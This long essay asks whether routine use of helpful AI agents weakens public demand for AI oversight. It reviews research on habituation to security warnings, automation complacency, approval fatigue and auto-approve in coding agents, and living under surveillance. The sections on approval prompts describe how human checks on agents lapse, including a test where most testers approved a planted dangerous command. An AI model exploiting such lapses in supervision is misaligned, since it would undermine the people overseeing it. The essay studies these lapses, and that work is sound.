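# Does Getting Used to Helpful AI Reduce Public Demand for Oversight?

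## What would it mean for people to get used to AI and stop asking for oversight?

Public demand for oversight of artificial intelligence is what people want their government to do about AI, how much it matters to them, and what they do to get it. Some writers fear that this demand will fade as people get used to AI, as they believe demand for oversight of cameras and data collection already has. Much of the fear concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as running code or making purchases, with limited human direction. When an agent works well, its user has few occasions to think about what could go wrong, and people seldom ask legislators to deal with dangers they have stopped thinking about.

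Several processes could produce that result, and they have different causes and different remedies. An invented case helps to separate them.

### One user over a year

Ruth owns a plumbing parts shop. In January she gives an AI agent access to her email and her business account so it can reorder stock. She is uneasy about it and would tell a pollster that the government ought to regulate AI agents. She has to confirm each order, and she reads every request.

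By March she clicks "approve" without reading. She has learned nothing new about the agent's reliability, and her estimate of the odds of a bad order is the same as in January, but she no longer notices the prompt. By June she has compared a few hundred deliveries with their invoices and found no mistakes, so she lowers her estimate and turns on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without her confirming each step. In September the company changes its terms so that it can keep her suppliers' prices. She objects, finds that she can refuse only by closing her account, and drops the subject. By December she has let go the part-time clerk who used to do the ordering. When her state's legislature takes up a bill that would require agents to get human confirmation before every payment, she hopes it fails.

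A neighbour would see only a worried person who went quiet, but the reason for her quiet was different each time.

Ruth's failure to take in the prompt by March is an example of **habituation**, a weaker response to a stimulus that comes from repetition alone, without any new evidence that the stimulus is harmless. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) distinguish habituation from habit in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. A habit, such as Ruth's click, is a learned sequence of acts that a cue sets off and that serves some goal. Habituation is an involuntary filtering of stimuli that have not led to anything relevant, and it needs no action.

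**Learning from experience** means becoming less concerned because use has given a person evidence about how risky or useful a thing is. Ruth's invoices are evidence of this kind, so she has some reason to be calmer in June, but how much depends on how rare the harm is. If each order carries an independent chance *p* of serious trouble, the chance that *n* orders pass without any is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and 500 orders a year, about 61% of owners in Ruth's position would see nothing go wrong that year, just as they would if their agent were perfectly safe. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) explains that people who know a risk only from a small sample of their own encounters have often not seen its rare outcomes. Ruth's invoices also hold no information about harms to other people or about AI systems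 she never uses, so they are weak evidence about whether AI needs rules.

**Resignation** means remaining concerned about something but believing that one can do nothing about it. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) describe the equivalent for personal data, in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They regard this as a rational response to consumer surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage the feeling of helplessness.

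People with a **stake in keeping the service** may also oppose oversight without becoming less concerned about AI. Ruth may think agents are as risky as ever and still oppose a bill that would mean hiring the clerk back. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen call the influence this gives a company "platform power". According to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, they argue that people build a large firm's service into their daily lives and may then oppose any rule that threatens it, so policymakers defer to the firm even without lobbying or campaign money. This allegiance weakens when events lead people to think as citizens instead of customers, or when a scandal turns users against the company.

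All four happen within one person, whereas **normalisation** is a change in what a society regards as ordinary and acceptable, and it can outlast any one person's habituation. Suppose Ruth sells the shop to a 25-year-old man who has never seen anyone order stock by hand. A shock can't revive his worry, because he never had one. Law can entrench this kind of change when it uses people's expectations as its standard, and some legal scholars argue that privacy law does this.

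### The properties of habituation

Of these processes, habituation has the most exact definition, though people often use the word in political argument without defining it. R. F. Thompson and W. A. Spencer published nine properties of habituation in 1966, and *Characteristics of Habituation*, a Florida State University teaching handout, lists them in plain words. Thompson later met with thirteen other researchers to revise the list. The resulting paper, Rankin, Abrams and colleagues' *Habituation revisited* (2009), kept most of the list and added a tenth property about habituation that persists. Four of the properties matter most here.

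- **Decline with repetition.** The response shrinks as the stimulus recurs, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it levels off. The usual curve is a negative exponential, which one can write as *r*(*n*) = *a* + (*r*₀ − *a*)*e*^(−*kn*), where *r*₀ is the first response, *a* the level at which it settles, *n* the number of repetitions and *k* the speed. If *k* were 0.1, Ruth's reaction would fall halfway to its floor in about seven prompts.
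- **Recovery after rest.** If the stimulus stops for a while, the response comes back at least in part.
- **Dishabituation.** A faded response returns after a strong or novel stimulus. The response in question is the one to the *original* stimulus. If Ruth reads about a disastrous AI failure and feels alarmed, that is an ordinary reaction to news. If she then starts reading her own approval prompts again, that is dishabituation.
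- **Generalisation.** Habituation to one stimulus carries over to similar ones. It carries over only so far, and the modern list, which Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) reproduce in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, puts the point the other way round: the decline shows some specificity to the stimulus.

Responses to weak stimuli fade fastest, and responses to very intense ones may not fade noticeably at all, so one would expect people to tune out a confirmation box long before they tune out a catastrophe. A dishabituating stimulus, which restores a faded response, loses its own effect with repetition, so a campaigner who sounds the same alarm every month may find that it works less well over time. Repetition also sometimes strengthens a response, which psychologists call sensitisation, so the theory doesn't guarantee that more contact with AI will make people calmer.

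The political argument seems weakest in assuming that habituation to one stimulus carries over to others. An approval prompt is not much like a news report about a dangerous AI model, and Ruth could stop noticing one while still reacting to the other. Habituation may also depend on place. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, give the example of a bedside clock whose owner never hears it in the bedroom, but lies awake listening to it after moving it beside the sofa for a night. They note that the evidence for such effects in humans is scant and mixed. But if attention to AI works this way, someone who has stopped noticing an agent at work might still react to one in a hospital.

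In *Why People Fail to Notice Horrors Around Them* (2024), the neuroscientist Sharot and the law professor Sunstein make the boldest case for applying the idea of habituation to politics. They argue that people habituate to war, corruption and discrimination as well as to the smell of coffee. Their main claim is that threats that start small and grow slowly provoke a weaker emotional reaction and less resistance. This goes beyond the formal list, which mostly describes one stimulus recurring unchanged. For gradual change to have the same effect, each step must be similar enough to the last for the weaker reaction to carry over. Permissions given to AI agents might well meet that condition, since a user can let an agent read email, then draft replies, then pay bills, and no single permission is much larger than the one before. Sharot and Sunstein add that "dishabituation entrepreneurs", people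 who have not got used to a wrong, can reverse the process by pointing it out until others see it again.

### Telling the processes apart

| Process | What has changed | Observation that would pick it out |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Ruth's reaction, but not her estimate of the risk | The reaction returns, at least partly, after some weeks without the agent or after an unfamiliar alert |
| Learning from experience | Her estimate of the risk | The lower estimate survives a break and rises only on evidence of errors |
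| Resignation | Her belief that she can do anything | She still reports concern, and she acts once a cheap control that works becomes available |
| Stake in the service | What a rule would cost her | Her opposition drops if the rule leaves the service intact or a good substitute exists |

These tests are harder to run than they look. A real AI accident is a poor way to separate habituation from learning, because it both startles people and gives them new information. Someone who had merely tuned out would become alert again, and someone who had concluded from a clean record that the risk was low would reasonably raise their estimate. A better test would startle people without telling them anything about the risk, for example by redesigning the approval screen. Testing people after a break is also difficult, because some habituation lasts for days or weeks. If Ruth is still calm when she returns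 from a short holiday, that doesn't prove her calm came from learning.

A more basic weakness of surveys is that they rely on self-reports, which Vance and colleagues point out are of little use for measuring habituation because people may not notice it happening. A pollster can detect resignation fairly directly, by asking whether respondents are concerned and then whether they think they can do anything about it. But respondents can't usefully report what they have stopped noticing, and the question may bring the subject back to mind, in which case the poll would record more concern than they usually feel.

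### From private calm to weaker rules

Demand for oversight has three levels: *preference* is wanting rules, *priority* is ranking them above other issues, and *pressure* is voting, organising or complaining to get them. Even in January, Ruth had only a preference. She voted based on rent and health insurance, and she never wrote to anyone about AI.

The four processes probably act on different layers. Habituation works on attention, so it should lower priority first. Resignation could remove pressure without changing preference. A stake in the service might turn Ruth against a particular bill while she still favours regulation in general. Only learning from experience looks likely to lower priority, preference and pressure together. American polls still show broad support for AI rules, but a poll that measures only preference could miss most of what concerns the worried writers.

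The worry is that routine use of AI makes people less concerned about it, so they become less interested in rules, which reduces political pressure and leads to weaker rules. Each of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

Routine use of AI could lower people's concern about it, but could just as well raise it by exposing them to errors they would not otherwise see. It could also lower their concern about their own agent without changing their concern about AI in general. If users are less concerned than non-users, they may have been less concerned before they started using AI.

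People who become less worried about AI may still want rules for it, since people often want rules for things that don't frighten them. A passenger who has never been nervous on a plane can still want inspectors to check the engines, and may be relaxed because those checks happen.

Political pressure may not fall much when the public's wish for oversight weakens, because most pressure on most issues comes from a small number of people who care a great deal. If the mildly worried majority loses interest while parents' groups, unions and people harmed by AI keep organising, legislators may hardly notice.

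*Less pressure yields weaker rules.* Rules also come from outside legislatures. The Blavatnik School's account of Culpepper and Thelen suggests that courts and competition authorities, which are relatively immune from public pressure, are better placed to mount lasting challenges to large technology firms.

This argument holds only if every link in the chain holds. As an illustration, if each of the four links had an independent 70% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time. Evidence for one link, however good, therefore cannot establish the conclusion. But public pressure for oversight could still fall even if one link is broken. Resignation and having a stake in the service both bypass the first half of the chain, because they remove pressure from people who are as concerned as ever.

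The question is pressing because AI use has spread very fast while governments are still writing the safety rules. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By late September it counted 1.2 billion weekly users, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) introduced agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities". In December it was rolling out one of these, an always-on agent called Dots, to paying users worldwide (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026).

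Agents are not yet routine, however. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, reports a survey of 7,675 people in which only 8% of US adults used agentic AI and 18% called agents a good idea. Most people have at most chatted with an AI system and have never given one access to a bank account. Because few people have used agents repeatedly, researchers can still measure what the others think before they start. A fall in public concern could keep legislators from passing strong rules, but if it came a few years later, with the rules already in force, it would mainly threaten their enforcement and renewal.

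## Do people stop checking what they are repeatedly asked to approve?

The prompts that Ruth stopped reading resemble computer security warnings, and psychologists have measured how people respond to those warnings when they are repeated. Most of the older studies showed people many warnings in one laboratory session, and several assumed that anyone who ignored a warning had habituated to it. Vance and colleagues ran two longer experiments, one in a brain scanner over a working week and one on students' own phones over three weeks.

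### Five days in a scanner

Fifteen young adults lay in the scanner at the same time of day on five consecutive days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe the content was. Twenty security warnings appeared four times a day and never changed. Another twenty appeared just as often, but the researchers varied their appearance each time by adding a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The other images were ordinary software screens, and twenty of them were new every day. Fatigue would weaken responses to everything, including the new screens, so the researchers could distinguish it from habituation.

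Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell as people saw the warnings repeatedly. The average number of fixations, the points where the eye comes to rest, also fell, from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention to the changing warnings fell too, but more slowly.

Attention partly recovered after a day's break. In the eye-tracking estimates, fixations fell by about a quarter of a fixation with each repeat, or roughly three quarters between a day's first and fourth showings. By the next session participants had regained 0.37 of a fixation, about half of the day's loss, and they started most sessions a little lower than the one before. The eye-tracking data also suggest that recovery shrank during the week, and the scans showed no significant recovery on the fifth day.

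All of this evidence concerns attention. Participants in the scanner could not choose whether to install anything. Outside the scanner, a person may barely glance at a familiar warning and still obey it, because they decided long ago how to respond to it.

### Three weeks on students' own phones

For the second experiment, the researchers built an Android app store and told students, falsely, that it had no connection with the research team. Each weekday for three weeks, the students chose three apps from a list of ten, installed them and ranked them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper, but four were alarming: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling web-browsing data. The researchers told students never to install an app that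 requested any of these four, warned that they could lose their course credit if they broke the rule too often, and made them pass a quiz on the forbidden permissions before they started.

Of the 134 students who began, 102 stayed past the first week. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday, far fewer than the volunteers in the scanner. The 55 students whose warning always looked the same rejected 87% of risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. The 47 whose warning changed its appearance each time rejected 87% at the start and 76% at the end.

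Each step in this decline was tiny. In the researchers' statistical model, leaving aside the effect of breaks, the chance *p* that a student with the unchanging warning rejects a risky app after *n* warnings is roughly

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 2.08 − 0.027*n*

Each warning cut the odds of a rejection by less than 3%, a change few people would notice in their own behavior. But at 4.74 warnings a day, a person would see about 71 in three five-day weeks, and the formula then gives a 54% chance of rejection, down from 89% at the start.

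Breaks seemed to help here as well. The odds of rejection were about 2.2 times as high when a warning came after a day or more without warnings. That estimate is uncertain, since it is significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test, but it is consistent with the scanner results.

Vance and colleagues raise an alternative explanation. No student came to any harm by installing a risky app, so by the third week some may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. This "crying wolf" effect, as the researchers call it, would be learning from experience rather than habituation. They reply that the students who saw the changing warning also came to no harm during the three weeks, yet kept rejecting most of the risky apps.

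This seems a good answer, because a new colour or animation can catch a student's attention but gives no information about whether an app is dangerous. The experiment therefore comes close to an ideal test. The 21-point gap between the groups at the end is hard to explain by a general belief that risky apps are safe, which suggests that repetition caused about two thirds of the 32-point fall in the group whose warning stayed the same. The 11-point fall in the changing-warning group could reflect that belief, habituation that the redesigns failed to prevent, or boredom with the task. However, students may have taken each new design for a new kind of warning with no record of false alarms, and the experiment can't rule that out.

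### Supervising a machine that is usually right

Unlike an app-store warning, an AI agent also produces work, and most of it is good. The person who approves its actions therefore sees a record of success build up, as Ruth did with her invoices. People often monitor a machine less because it has been reliable, which researchers call **automation complacency**.

The concern is much older than generative AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which automating the routine part of a job turns the worker into a supervisor but takes away the practice she needs to step in when the machine fails. Complacency is a mix of habituation and learning, and some of it is sensible because checking takes time. The twelve regular AI users interviewed for the paper mostly described a trade-off. They checked less when the stakes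 were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had already shown it could do the job. Some did this knowingly, while others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention.

One interviewee became careful again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist, which the interviewee said "snapped me out of it". The interviewee may have dishabituated or simply learned that the system was unreliable. Dissanayake and colleagues do not settle how long the renewed care lasts.

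They then gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a silent defect that passed the automated checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, even when they checked the code. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others misread evidence of the defect.

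Doctors make similar mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment doesn't show how much of their deference came from those suggestions and how much from already being inclined to believe the software.

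People are also poor at noticing when a system gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked through four blocks of cases with an AI system whose reliability declined. Only 12.5% reported afterwards that they had noticed, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes. Yet their average trust rating fell from 3.40 to 3.03, so they seem to have responded a little to the errors even though most couldn't report the cause.

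### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

Most of these studies last about an hour per person, but *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses public records from GitHub, the website where programmers share and review code, to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by five AI agents between January and July 2025. Reviewers can approve code, comment on it or ask for changes before it enters a project, so a reviewer who had stopped paying attention ought to approve more and write less of substance.

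Reviewers approved 30.5% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. Among the 173 people with at least twenty reviews, the rate rose more steeply, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.8% in the last. The rise was gradual, with no point at which people suddenly stopped checking. But individuals varied a good deal, and 28% of the 400 approved a smaller share over time.

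The comments showed no matching decline. Yu and colleagues measured how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often a comment pointed to specific code, and whether it asked for action. None of these measures fell significantly with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Reviewers' wording changed over time, but in a different direction for each person.

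That is weaker evidence of continued care than it appears, because a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading leaves no comment to analyse. The rise in approvals is ambiguous too. The agents may have improved over those seven months, or reviewers may have learned which kinds of submission were safe to pass, and in either case they would have been right to approve more. Showing complacency would require evidence that more defects got through, which approval rates don't provide. The reviewers were also far from approving everything, since they withheld approval more than half the time even in their last tenth of reviews.

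### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, a coding agent sold by Anthropic, originally asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. It uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click through so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate was 97% by August.

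A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped checking. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands. To find out whether people are checking, a researcher has to plant something they should catch.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through the session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

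The share of testers who caught the command fell from 17% to 5% within one session, which is what habituation would produce. But about 83% missed it even when it came early, so most of the failure can't have come from a long run of prompts in that session, though experienced testers may have brought old habits with them. The students in the app-store experiment started at 87%. They had just passed a quiz on what to refuse and had course credit at risk, whereas the testers had no such list and none of their own files to lose. How well people check seems to depend at least as much on whether they know what to look for and have something at stake as on how often they have been asked.

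An experiment without repeated tasks supports the same conclusion. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic released in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a single dataset and a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Afterwards, 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Because both options were defensible, the analysts hadn't made mistakes, but they had let the agent decide even though this was their first task.

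Anthropic published the tester results while arguing for its own product, a mode in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but wants more independent verification of the company's security claims. The results for human testers also call for some caution, because those who had seen fifty prompts may have differed from the others in their tasks or way of working, and people probably protect a stranger's test files less carefully than their own.

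### Two readings of the rise in auto-approve

Some users stop answering approval prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code use to study how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent mid-task more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

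One worrying interpretation is that people become less vigilant when nothing goes wrong. They check each step at first, then hand over control to software that could still do something disastrous. On this view, the use of auto-approve rises steadily for the same reason that the students' rejection rate fell.

Anthropic prefers a different explanation, that experienced users still supervise but do it differently. A beginner who approves every action seldom needs to interrupt. Someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in, and the higher interruption rate among experienced users may mean that they are doing this.

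The interruptions count against the idea that experienced users simply stop supervising, but they are a weak measure of vigilance. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interrupting, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. A person can interrupt for any of these reasons without having looked for dangerous actions. The rate is also measured per turn. If experienced users set longer tasks, so that each turn contained twice as many actions, their 9% per turn would mean fewer interruptions per action than the beginners' 5%. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, but the agent's success rate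 on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may well have been right to step in less.

Both readings assume that individual users changed their behavior, but they may not have. The curves compare accounts at different levels of experience, and the people who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who start. Suppose that a fifth of new users always auto-approve everything and the rest never do. If the first group were about 2.7 times as likely to keep using the product for 750 sessions, the share of auto-approved sessions would still rise from 20% to 40%. The published figures don't rule out this selection effect.

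Anthropic lists further limits. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Manual approval was the default, so part of the rise in auto-approve may just be people finding a setting they already wanted. The data also come from one company's product, and its users overwhelmingly write software, which they can test before releasing it. A lawyer or a doctor often can't check an agent's work as easily. People in those fields might hand over control more slowly, or with less chance of catching errors.

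Researchers may not be able to collect figures like these again. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, now lists auto mode as the default for terminal sessions in recent versions. New users who never see a stream of prompts can't get used to them, and keeping the default reveals little about how much a user trusts the agent.

### From unread prompts to public rules

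None of these researchers asked participants what they wanted from government. The closest evidence is a survey that Vance and colleagues gave their students at the end of the three weeks. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6.03 on average, against 1.97 for the harmless ones. By then, those who saw the unchanging warning were installing nearly half of the risky apps they came across. They often ignored the warning, but when asked, they still thought that selling their browsing data was a serious matter.

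The survey has weaknesses. The researchers had taught the students that these permissions were dangerous, the question itself reminded them of the danger, and there was no first-day rating to show whether their concern had fallen. But the survey does show that people can check much less than they used to and still say they are very concerned, so their behaviour at the prompt is a poor guide to their opinions.

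Inattention can be limited to one kind of request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. People turn down plans because they want something done differently, so this isn't a clean comparison of vigilance. Still, if inattention to one dialogue box doesn't carry over to another in the same program, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a bill in the legislature. It might even increase demand for oversight, because someone who knows that she clicks through prompts could reasonably want an inspector to do the checking for her. Only studies that measure policy views directly can settle which effect is larger.

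Unread prompts matter more for deciding what kind of rule would work. Anthropic argues that requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without stopping, but the experiments on warnings give its argument some support. The payment bill in Ruth's state would bring back the prompt she had stopped reading. The experiments suggest that a better bill would require confirmation only for large payments or payments to new suppliers, and would vary how the request looks. Legislators could drop the stricter version for these reasons even if voters wanted rules as much as before.

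## Does concern about surveillance fade when people live with it?

People who expect the public to get used to AI often cite surveillance as the precedent. Unlike an approval prompt, a camera or tracking program requires no response from the person it records, so researchers can't insert a dangerous request and see who catches it. They have to ask people how they feel about being recorded and what they do to avoid it, and repeat the questions over a long enough period to see a change.

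### Homes full of sensors

In the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, ten Finnish households let researchers install video cameras with microphones and log their use of computers, wireless networks, smartphones, televisions, DVDs and store loyalty cards. *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012) covers the first six months. The twelve participants answered questions every month, and the researchers interviewed them after six and twelve months.

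Aalto University's *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012) reports that the surveillance annoyed, worried or angered all but one of the participants. The researchers were surprised that computer logging disturbed people as much as the cameras did. Discomfort levelled off after about three months, but one household quit at six months because the loss of privacy and anonymity had become unbearable.

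The researchers attribute the levelling off to avoidance, although it looks like habituation. Almost all the participants changed their behaviour to control what the system could pick up. Some hid activities from the sensors, and others did them outside the home. A man who starts undressing out of the camera's sight will report less discomfort, even if he hates being filmed naked as much as he did before.

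If a disrupted routine leaves people with nowhere to hide from the camera, those who were avoiding it will mind it as much as they did at first, while those who had got used to it won't care. Oulasvirta said the new routines made the home "fragile" because any unexpected social event could call them into question or prevent them. That favours avoidance over habituation as the explanation, although according to the paper's summary, people can gradually become accustomed to surveillance "even if they oppose it". Such people might still vote for a law against it.

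Twelve volunteers who answered an internet advertisement can't represent Finland or any other country. The household that found the surveillance unbearable left the study, so averages taken afterward leave out people who minded it a great deal. Most people under surveillance in ordinary life can't leave so easily.

In *The paradox of privacy protection*, the French researchers Roques, Vidal and colleagues (2025) describe nearly the opposite outcome. Between 2018 and 2022, four successive pairs of students each spent an academic year in a flat with more than 70 sensors that recorded movement, interaction and energy use. The students paid no rent or bills. The researchers held 48 interviews with them, and the students could also write in logbooks.

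At first, the students protected themselves. One left parts of the flat unheated despite being cold, because she knew the researchers could see her energy use. Others swept the floor and washed up when they didn't feel like it, or asked the researchers for reassurance about where the data went. In the later interviews, students described giving up these efforts, which had worn them out, and some said they had forgotten the sensors altogether.

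Roques and colleagues call this habituation to surveillance, citing the standard scientific definition, but their interviews suggest a mixture of habituation and other reactions. The student who forgot the cameras had probably habituated. Another, who said "our data are collected whatever we do", sounds resigned. A third decided that the data were not important, so she had lowered her estimate of the risk, though it is unclear what evidence she had. A fourth was tired of behaving perfectly. An observer who saw only that these students had stopped protecting themselves would think they were all equally unconcerned.

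Their unease did not fade in the same way. Throughout each year, students kept mentioning the constant presence of the sensors, possible misuse of the data and the fear that the researchers would judge them. The interviewers asked about fears every month, which may have reminded students of worries they would not otherwise have thought about. But a question should not have been enough to bring these worries back if they had gone.

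People in Helsinki kept protecting themselves as their discomfort levelled off, while those in the French flat stopped even though some discomfort remained. This may be because it is fairly easy to step out of a camera's view but hard to hide one's heating, cooking and movements from 70 sensors for a year.

The French study probably made surveillance easier to get used to than it usually is. The researchers excluded applicants who scored high on neuroticism, told the students exactly what data they collected, and let them stop the transmission in an emergency. Roques and colleagues acknowledge that this reassurance may have contributed to habituation. Their analysis also relies on what the students said in interviews rather than on the sensor records, although they present the results as evidence of actual behaviour.

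People who choose surveillance for themselves can get used to it and still sometimes wonder whether they are being filmed. For *Surveillance On/Off*, Mäkinen (2016) interviewed 13 Finns who had installed security systems in their homes or country houses. They had grown used to the equipment, and many said they would no longer want to be without it. But one woman described sitting on the sofa with her companion when they suddenly remembered that a camera was pointing at them and couldn't work out whether it was filming.

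Yet several of the camera owners switched the system off when they were at home, and some unplugged it to be certain. One did so because she had a "nasty feeling" that someone could hack into it. Although she had got used to owning a camera, she was still uneasy about being in front of it. The owners' continued unease is stronger evidence than their satisfaction, because they had bought the systems and many described themselves as fairly pro-surveillance.

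Studies like these also need to show that people changed their behaviour in the first place. *How we browse* (2021) tested whether volunteers who had let researchers record their web browsing acted differently at the start, when the consent form was fresh in their minds. Neither the number of actions nor the time spent online differed significantly between the first and second halves of the study. Without a record of the volunteers' browsing before the study, we can't tell whether they never held back or held back throughout.

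### Gradual intrusion and the starting point

The households in Finland and France went from ordinary privacy to heavy surveillance in a day. Surveillance is usually introduced more gradually, and Sharot and Sunstein's argument about politics implies that people should then resist it less.

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2012), in *The impact of relative standards on the propensity to disclose*, tested something close to this by changing the order of personal questions. People disclosed more when the questions started with the most intrusive and became milder than when they started mild and became more intrusive. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a gradual build-up lowered people's guard.

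This happens because people judge each request against the ones before it. An intrusive question stands out after a few harmless ones, while a moderately personal question seems harmless after a very intrusive one. If the same happens with permissions for AI agents, a company might get more access by asking for everything and then settling for less than by starting with email and working up to the bank account.

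The result counts against the idea that any gradual increase dulls people's reactions, but less so for the slow increases that Sharot and Sunstein have in mind. Respondents to a short questionnaire can easily remember the milder question they have just answered, but a person whose employer adds one form of monitoring a year may no longer remember working without any. To test the effect of slow increases, researchers would have to spread the requests over months and give another group only the final request.

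The same researchers also showed that people's starting point affects how much they seem to value privacy. In an experiment in *What is privacy worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein had shoppers choose between a $10 gift card that left their purchases anonymous and a $12 card that made them traceable. A shopper should take the $10 card if anonymity is worth more than $2 to her and the $12 card if it is worth less, whichever card she was holding when she chose.

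About half of the people who started with anonymity refused extra money to give it up, while only about one in ten of those who started without it chose it. The researchers attribute such gaps to the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it. They also found that people tended to value privacy either very highly or very little, and that the same person could switch from one extreme to the other depending on how the researchers asked.

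Each shopper in this experiment made a single choice, so nobody had a chance to get used to anything. But the experiment suggests how normalisation could lower the value people put on privacy without anyone's reaction fading. People who grow up with traceable purchases, like the group that started with the $12 card, might ask for less privacy than their parents did, even if both generations had the same underlying tastes. By the same reasoning, making privacy the default might lead people to value it more. Choices over a few dollars on a gift card are weak evidence for a claim about generations, but the experiment does show that accepting surveillance is poor proof of not caring about it.

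Recent interviews with drivers may illustrate a low starting level of concern. For *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 Americans who regularly drove cars with automated driving features, most of them Teslas. These cars record their surroundings and location, and many also film the driver. Only three of the 16 raised specific privacy concerns about the car. In 15 of the interviews, drivers compared the car with phones, apps or other technology that already collected their data. One driver said of being worried about his privacy in the car, "Maybe I should be but I'm not."

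This resembles generalisation, since the drivers seem to have treated the car as another phone. But the interviews took place after they had driven the cars for months, and nobody had measured their concern beforehand, so they may have been unconcerned from the start. People who dislike in-car cameras are also less likely to buy such a car.

Perry and Ammari mostly interpret the drivers' attitude as resignation. Some drivers fit that description, including several who assumed that outsiders already had access to the data. Many of the others gave reasons for being calm, saying that they trusted the manufacturer, that the car needed the data to drive well, or that the company kept the data to itself. Someone who thinks her data is safe isn't resigned, though she may be wrong, and new information could change her mind.

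One driver did get new information, because she lived in California, where residents can obtain their cars' logs. She found second-by-second records of her speed and of when the doors had opened. The detail surprised her, but she struggled to say what harm it could do. She was already the most privacy-conscious person in the group, so her reaction is weak evidence of how the indifferent majority would respond.

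### Reminders that someone is watching

If concern about surveillance lies dormant, a reminder should bring it back. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), sent 19 prompts over six weeks to a representative sample of 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, randomly chosen from two versions. One version, sent with a probability of 70%, dealt with the tracking of personal data, and the other covered the same subject without mentioning tracking. For example, the tracking version of one article described women deleting period-tracking apps because of a new abortion ban in some American states, and the other version described the ban itself. The researchers told participants that the study was about online news.

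After each article, participants said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject online. They could also decline to search for related information or to answer a personal question. Because each person saw both kinds of article, the researchers could compare that person's responses to the two.

The reminders had small but clear effects. Comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 on a five-point scale. The odds that a person felt comfortable searching fell by 13%, and the odds of answering the personal question fell by 23%. But participants' sense of being watched barely changed, averaging 3.77 out of 5 after articles about tracking and 3.69 after the others. Most already believed companies or governments were watching them, and just mentioning it made them a little more cautious.

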